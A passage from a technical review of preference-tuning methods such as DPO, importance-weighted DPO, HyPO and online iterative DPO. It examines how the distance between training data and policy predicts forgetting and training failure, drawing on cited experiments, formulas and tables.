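A simulation in the same paper comes closest to directly testing whether target distance predicts forgetting. It represents policies as mixtures of bell curves and moves the new task's curve further from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting when the new curve was near, and more as the curve moved away.

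A test of training on new documents found even weaker support for KL as a predictor of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports correlations between the two that range from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, the documents and the skill. With only six runs behind each correlation, any value weaker than about 0.81 in either direction could easily be chance, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the network's internals instead and finds that supervised fine-tuning disrupts more of the original model's circuits than reinforcement learning does.

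The document-training paper has a more promising predictor, which is available in advance. Instruction following, maths and coding, which the model had gained in its earlier post-training, eroded most. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Both the gain and the loss are calculated from the instruct model's score, so noise in that score inflates the correlation somewhat, but many of the changes are too large for noise to explain. If preference training behaves the same way, refusals would be among the skills most at risk, since models also learn them late.

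### Comparing the predictors

None of these studies computes target distance alongside the measurement it tests, so the comparison below draws on separate experiments.

| Measurement | What it forecasts | When it is available | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target distance | Difficulty of learning the target, in worst-case theorems | Before training | Many samples per prompt and a reward model |
| CHES score | Which pairs make preferred responses less likely | Before training | One pass over the pairs |
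| Gain from earlier post-training | Which skills later fine-tuning erodes | Before training | Benchmark scores for two existing models |
| KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) | Roughly when quality peaks, for one model and method | During training | New samples at each checkpoint |
| KL(π₀ ‖ π̂) on the new task | Average loss of other skills | During training | One set of samples from π₀, rescored at each checkpoint |
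| Loss, ranking accuracy, margin | Little about response quality | During training | Almost nothing |

For UltraFeedback, computing the CHES scores took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, which is little compute compared with estimating target distance. A developer could reasonably use both, because they detect different problems that can occur independently. CHES scores identify pairs whose two responses are nearly identical, and target distance identifies data that leave out the responses the target favours.

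Neither kind of KL needs a reward model, but both average over prompts and skills, so they can miss a loss of skill as narrow as the one in Yuan's sorting task. If the developer can name a behaviour in advance, such as refusing unsafe requests, testing it on a few hundred prompts at each checkpoint measures the failure directly and takes about as much sampling as measuring the reverse KL.

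## Interventions that bring data and policy closer

If a large distance between the target policy and the data makes training fail, shrinking that distance should help, and help most where it was largest. Researchers have tried four interventions that could test this, though each changes something different.

| Intervention | What it changes | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training before DPO | Moves π_ref towards the preferred responses in the data | One more training stage |
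| Importance weighting | Weights the pairs to imitate samples from the current policy | Almost none |
| Fresh samples for the KL penalty | Holds the learned policy nearer to π_ref | Sampling during training |
| New pairs in each round | Moves the data along with the policy | Sampling and new labels |

### Do gradients vanish on unlikely responses?

Supervised training on the preferred responses, often called a warm start, makes those responses likely before DPO begins. One argument for it is that DPO can't learn from responses that π_ref almost never gives. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, a paper on models that answer questions about images, put it in terms of the weight on each pair's gradient:

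$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)$$

The argument that a pair's weight goes to zero as π_ref(y_w) approaches zero assumes that π(y_w) stays fixed, so that the implicit reward of y_w goes to infinity. But DPO starts with π equal to π_ref, so both ratios are 1, both implicit rewards are 0, and the weight is 0.5 for every pair, however unlikely its responses are.

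If the gradient vanishes, it must do so later in training. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) takes this version of the argument from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025). In this version, the first few updates can greatly change the log probabilities of very unlikely responses, after which the weight is tiny and learning stalls.

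For example, suppose two responses of 100 tokens each have a log probability of −300 under π_ref, while the model's own responses of that length are around −50. Training raises the preferred response to −290 and lowers the rejected one to −340. At β = 0.1, the weight is now σ(−5), or 0.007, so the pair has almost no further effect. The gradient vanishes because the pair is already fitted, even though the preferred response is still 240 nats less likely than the model's usual output and the model never writes anything like it.

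A warm start can avoid this, but it also changes DPO's target policy. The supervised model becomes the new π_ref, and the target policy is a reweighted π_ref. Suppose the preferred response has a reward 0.5 above all others and β = 0.1, so reweighting multiplies its odds by 148. If π_ref produces it once in a million samples, the target produces it 0.015% of the time. If supervised training first raises its probability to 1%, the target produces it 60% of the time. The KL penalty is relative to the new reference, so it doesn't penalize the movement during supervised training.

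### Tests of a supervised warm start

In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a warm start, meaning supervised training before DPO, under a severe mismatch between data and policy. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text, on preference pairs gathered for a different family of models. Training with the warm start was more stable than DPO alone. It also ended with the lowest loss and the highest share of correctly ranked pairs, ahead of both DPO alone and DPO with a supervised term in the loss.

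This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only loss and ranking accuracy, which are poor measures of response quality. The plain DPO run also used β = 0.001. At that value, separating a pair by 46 nats lowers its loss only from 0.693 to 0.670, so we should expect slow convergence with or without a mismatch. The gradient weight can't have vanished either, since it falls to 0.01 only at a gap of about 4,600 nats.

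Tiwari and colleagues ran a much better test. While a teacher model learns maths by reinforcement learning, it produces a large archive of correct and incorrect solutions, which developers usually throw away. They used an archive from Qwen3-4B to train five students no larger than the teacher. The warm start used one correct solution to each of the 519 problems the teacher always solved. DPO then used 10,378 pairs from problems the teacher solved only sometimes. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths benchmarks.

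| Student | Untrained | Supervised stage only | DPO only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 57.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4% | 41.2% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.9% | 36.8% | 37.3% | 37.5% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 23.5% | 35.0% | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.7% | 13.8% | 1.9% | 13.6% |

The researchers also measured how much the data overlapped with each untrained student, using the average log probability per token that the student assigned to the preferred solutions. Gemma had the lowest overlap, and DPO alone did not improve its accuracy. Adding the warm start to DPO raised Gemma's accuracy by 11.7 points and changed the other students' accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.2 points. The gain was largest for the student furthest from the data, as expected if distance causes DPO to fail.

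The last column fits that account less well. If distance stopped DPO from working on Gemma, DPO should have started to work once the warm start had reduced that distance. Instead, adding DPO after the supervised stage changed Gemma's accuracy from 13.8% to 13.6%, and from 13.1% to 13.4% with a second, larger teacher. For this student, the warm start was a substitute for DPO but didn't make DPO effective. The 519 examples may have been too few to close the gap, in which case a longer warm start might have done more. Gemma was also by far the weakest of the five at maths, so the effects of low overlap and low ability are hard to separate, and each configuration had only one training run.

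Another comparison in the same paper changes closeness while keeping more things fixed. The researchers fine-tuned students on the same problems and the same number of examples, using either a random correct solution to each problem or the correct solution to which the student assigned the highest probability. With the first teacher, choosing the likeliest solution raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark for all four students tested, by 3.2 to 4.5 points, with Gemma gaining the least. With the second teacher, Gemma gained the most, 4.1 points, and SmolLM3 lost 1.3. So closer data usually helped, but the benefit didn't reliably increase with the initial distance. These runs used imitation, which is probably more sensitive than DPO to who wrote the data.

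Other work changes several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of distance. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* has an expert correct the model's faulty image descriptions, then aligns both the original and corrected versions with the policy. With 4,800 examples, the method cut the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the AMBER benchmark by 13.26% more than the previous best method, which used 16,000. Some of that gain could come from the expert's corrections rather than the reduced distance.

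### Importance weighting

The second intervention keeps the dataset and changes how much each pair counts. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where π is the policy at that point in training. A pair counts four times as much if both of its responses have become twice as likely, and a quarter as much if both have become half as likely. If the responses came from π_ref, the weighted average over the dataset equals, in expectation, the average over pairs sampled from the current policy. In effect, the method (IS-DPO) tries to turn offline data into online data without generating anything.

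The trouble is variance. When both responses are independent samples from π_ref, each ratio has a mean of 1 and a mean square of C, the coverage coefficient of the current policy relative to π_ref. The weight is their product, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(w)=C^2-1$$

and N pairs are worth only about N/C² fresh ones. At C = 10, a dataset of 10,000 pairs has an effective size of about 100. In the earlier example of 100 tokens with slightly different probabilities, C was 2.8 million, and no dataset would be large enough. Importance weighting is therefore accurate when the policy has hardly moved, and breaks down when the distance is large, which is where a developer would want it.

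The researchers deal with this by capping the weight. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, but they clearly mean the smaller, given their description.) The best cap they tried was about 2.7, which keeps a weight from rising much but still lets it fall to almost zero. If both responses in a pair have lost 2 nats of log probability, the weight is e⁻⁴, or 0.018. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, and the average ratio fell during training. The policy therefore learned from fewer and fewer pairs, an effect the researchers compare to early stopping.

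IS-DPO worked well as a form of early stopping. In the Llama-3.2-3B summarization runs described earlier, where plain DPO declined at β = 0.01, IS-DPO settled at a KL of about 30 nats from π_ref and its win rate held up. At the more usual β = 0.05, with one pass over each dataset, the differences were smaller. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's replies to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, IS-DPO scored 6.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for χPO, which has a stronger penalty.

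This is the best controlled of the four interventions, since the labels, responses and number of passes stayed the same. The benefit was also largest at small β, where the target is furthest away. But a small β also lets the policy drift further, and IS-DPO helped there by stopping the drift. Like any weighting scheme, it couldn't supply evidence about responses missing from the dataset, because there is nothing to weight. The correction also assumes that π_ref generated the data, which isn't true of UltraFeedback.

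### Fresh samples for the KL penalty

Hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO, gives DPO the limit on KL that RLHF already has in Song and colleagues' theorem. At each training step, it

1. takes a batch of recorded pairs and computes the ordinary DPO loss;
2. samples responses from the current policy, without labelling them;
3. uses those samples to estimate KL(π ‖ π_ref), and adds the estimate to the loss with a weight λ.

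The extra KL term lowers the probability of a sampled response that has become much more likely than it was under π_ref. In the three-response example near the start of this report, the comparisons left the probability of y₃ undetermined. Among the policies that fit those comparisons equally well, the one with the lowest KL gives the three responses probabilities of 0.47, 0.17 and 0.36. The term therefore determines the probability of the unseen response y₃, but it contains no information about whether y₃ is a good response.

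On Reddit summarization with Pythia models, HyPO improved quality, as judged by GPT-4, and reduced drift. The table gives means over three seeds, with standard deviations for the win rates.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 ± 2.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 ± 1.9% | 49.0 |

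The difference at 2.8B is much larger than the noise, but the difference at 1.4B is only about twice its standard error. A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback with updates to only its last four layers. Plain DPO lowered the model's score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO.

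HyPO uses no new labels and no reward model, so better data can't explain its gains. But it uses more compute, because the model has to generate text at every step, and it applies a stronger penalty overall, since λ comes on top of β. A DPO run with β raised until its KL matched HyPO's would show whether the gains come from applying the penalty to fresh samples or just from a stronger penalty.

The 2.8B model drifted further under DPO and also gained more from HyPO (6.1 points against 4.3). But this compares only two models, and it measures realised drift rather than distance to the target policy. HyPO does not change the target distance, the dataset or π_ref. If it works for the reason its designers give, the result is evidence that uncontrolled movement away from π_ref does harm, which is a narrower claim than that a distant target does harm. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on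 summarization.

### How coverage can improve itself

Sampling new pairs from the current policy in every round is the most direct way to keep the data close to that policy. Kim and colleagues use what they call the coverage improvement principle to explain why this could work so well. A policy closer to the target produces data that cover the target better, which makes the next update more accurate and brings the policy closer still.

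Their analysis assumes a policy that is linear in known features, and labels that follow the true preferences. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each of n prompts, a judge picks the better one, and DPO trains on that batch alone, with the original π_ref still in the loss. Let r_k be the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after k rounds, R the distance at the start, and C(r) the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance r of the target. For β around 1/R, and leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for the number of features, one round gives

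$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{R^2\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

C depends on r_k. In the worst cases the researchers construct, C(r) is about e^r, so C falls very quickly as the policy improves. With R = 10 and batches of 100,000 pairs, the formula gives the following.

| Round | C of the data in that round | Distance to the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 109 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.04 |

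An offline learner with all 300,000 pairs from π_ref would end at a distance of 2.7, because all of its data have the original C. It would need over a billion pairs to reach 0.04.

The process has to get started, though. With batches of 10,000, the formula allows a distance of 14.8 after the first round, which is worse than the starting distance of 10, so there is no guarantee of any progress. This is the batch-size condition, which requires n to exceed roughly C(R), the coverage coefficient at the start. When it holds, the theorem bounds the error after K rounds by

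$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_K\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)\;\lesssim\;\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{n},\;R^2\eta^{2K}\right)$$

for some η below 1. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the first is what an ordinary well-covered dataset of size n would leave. So initial distance still matters for an online method, since it sets the smallest batch that works. After that, it hardly affects the final accuracy. If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, the middle rounds can be small, and the best use of a labelling budget is a large first batch, when coverage is bad, and a large last one for precision.

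The formula also predicts that online training helps most when the target policy is far from the offline data. With R = 3 and the same numbers of pairs, the offline learner ends at 0.025 and the online learner at 0.010, a factor of less than three, compared with about 70 at R = 10.

A further theorem from Kim and colleagues suggests that closer data are not always better. If half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to vary the features as evenly as possible, two rounds are enough and the coverage coefficient disappears from the bound. The fixed distribution works because it contains informative comparisons in every direction, even if it resembles neither the current policy nor the target. However, nobody could compute it for real text, because that would require solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every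 prompt.

### What new pairs add in practice

To test the principle, Kim and colleagues first trained a 1.4B Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. The online version used five rounds of new pairs labelled by a reward model, while the offline version made five passes over the first round's pairs. The online model kept improving, but the offline one levelled off early and then got worse.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with a reward model as the judge. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8% after the first online round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third. Offline training, with three passes over the first round's pairs, reached 41.3%. The first online round is in effect one pass over those same pairs, so two more passes added about 1.4 points, while two rounds with new pairs added 5.6. The online and offline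 models scored about the same on six general benchmarks, though the offline model was 1.6 points better on TruthfulQA.

The number of passes was equal, but the online runs used three to five times as many distinct labeled pairs. Drawing that many pairs from π_ref at the start would be a fairer comparison. The protein experiment suggests this wouldn't close the gap, since extra offline data hardly helped there. The experiments also didn't measure coverage, so they don't show that it improved between rounds. The shrinking gains of 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points fit fast convergence, but most kinds of training show diminishing returns.

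They didn't vary the initial distance either. The best evidence on that prediction still comes from Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, where fresh samples mattered a lot when the best responses were rare under π_ref and very little when they were common. A causal account requires this pattern, but the experiments used artificial rewards.

Some iterative methods also replace π_ref with the latest policy in each round, which moves the target. If each round fully reaches its optimum, K rounds lead to

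$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Five rounds at β = 0.1 thus have the same target as one round at β = 0.02, and each update to the reference moves the target further away. Kim and colleagues saw signs of this with REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a version that corrects for the compounding reached 44.1% in its last round. The effect is small, and updating the reference can also help. Yu and colleagues split one set of pairs into three parts and updated the reference between them, which raised the average score on their own benchmark from 59.3 to 61.0.

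Fresh pairs don't help if the labels are poor. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had the model they were training write 32 responses to each question about diagrams, charts and science problems. They built one set of pairs by judging only outcomes. For the other, a judge model checked every response against a list of criteria written for that question, and a preferred response had to meet nearly all the essential ones. Training on the first set lowered average accuracy from 81.1% to 75.8%, while training on the second raised it to 82.7%. The same policy wrote all the responses, so the data's distance from the policy can't explain the 6.9-point difference.
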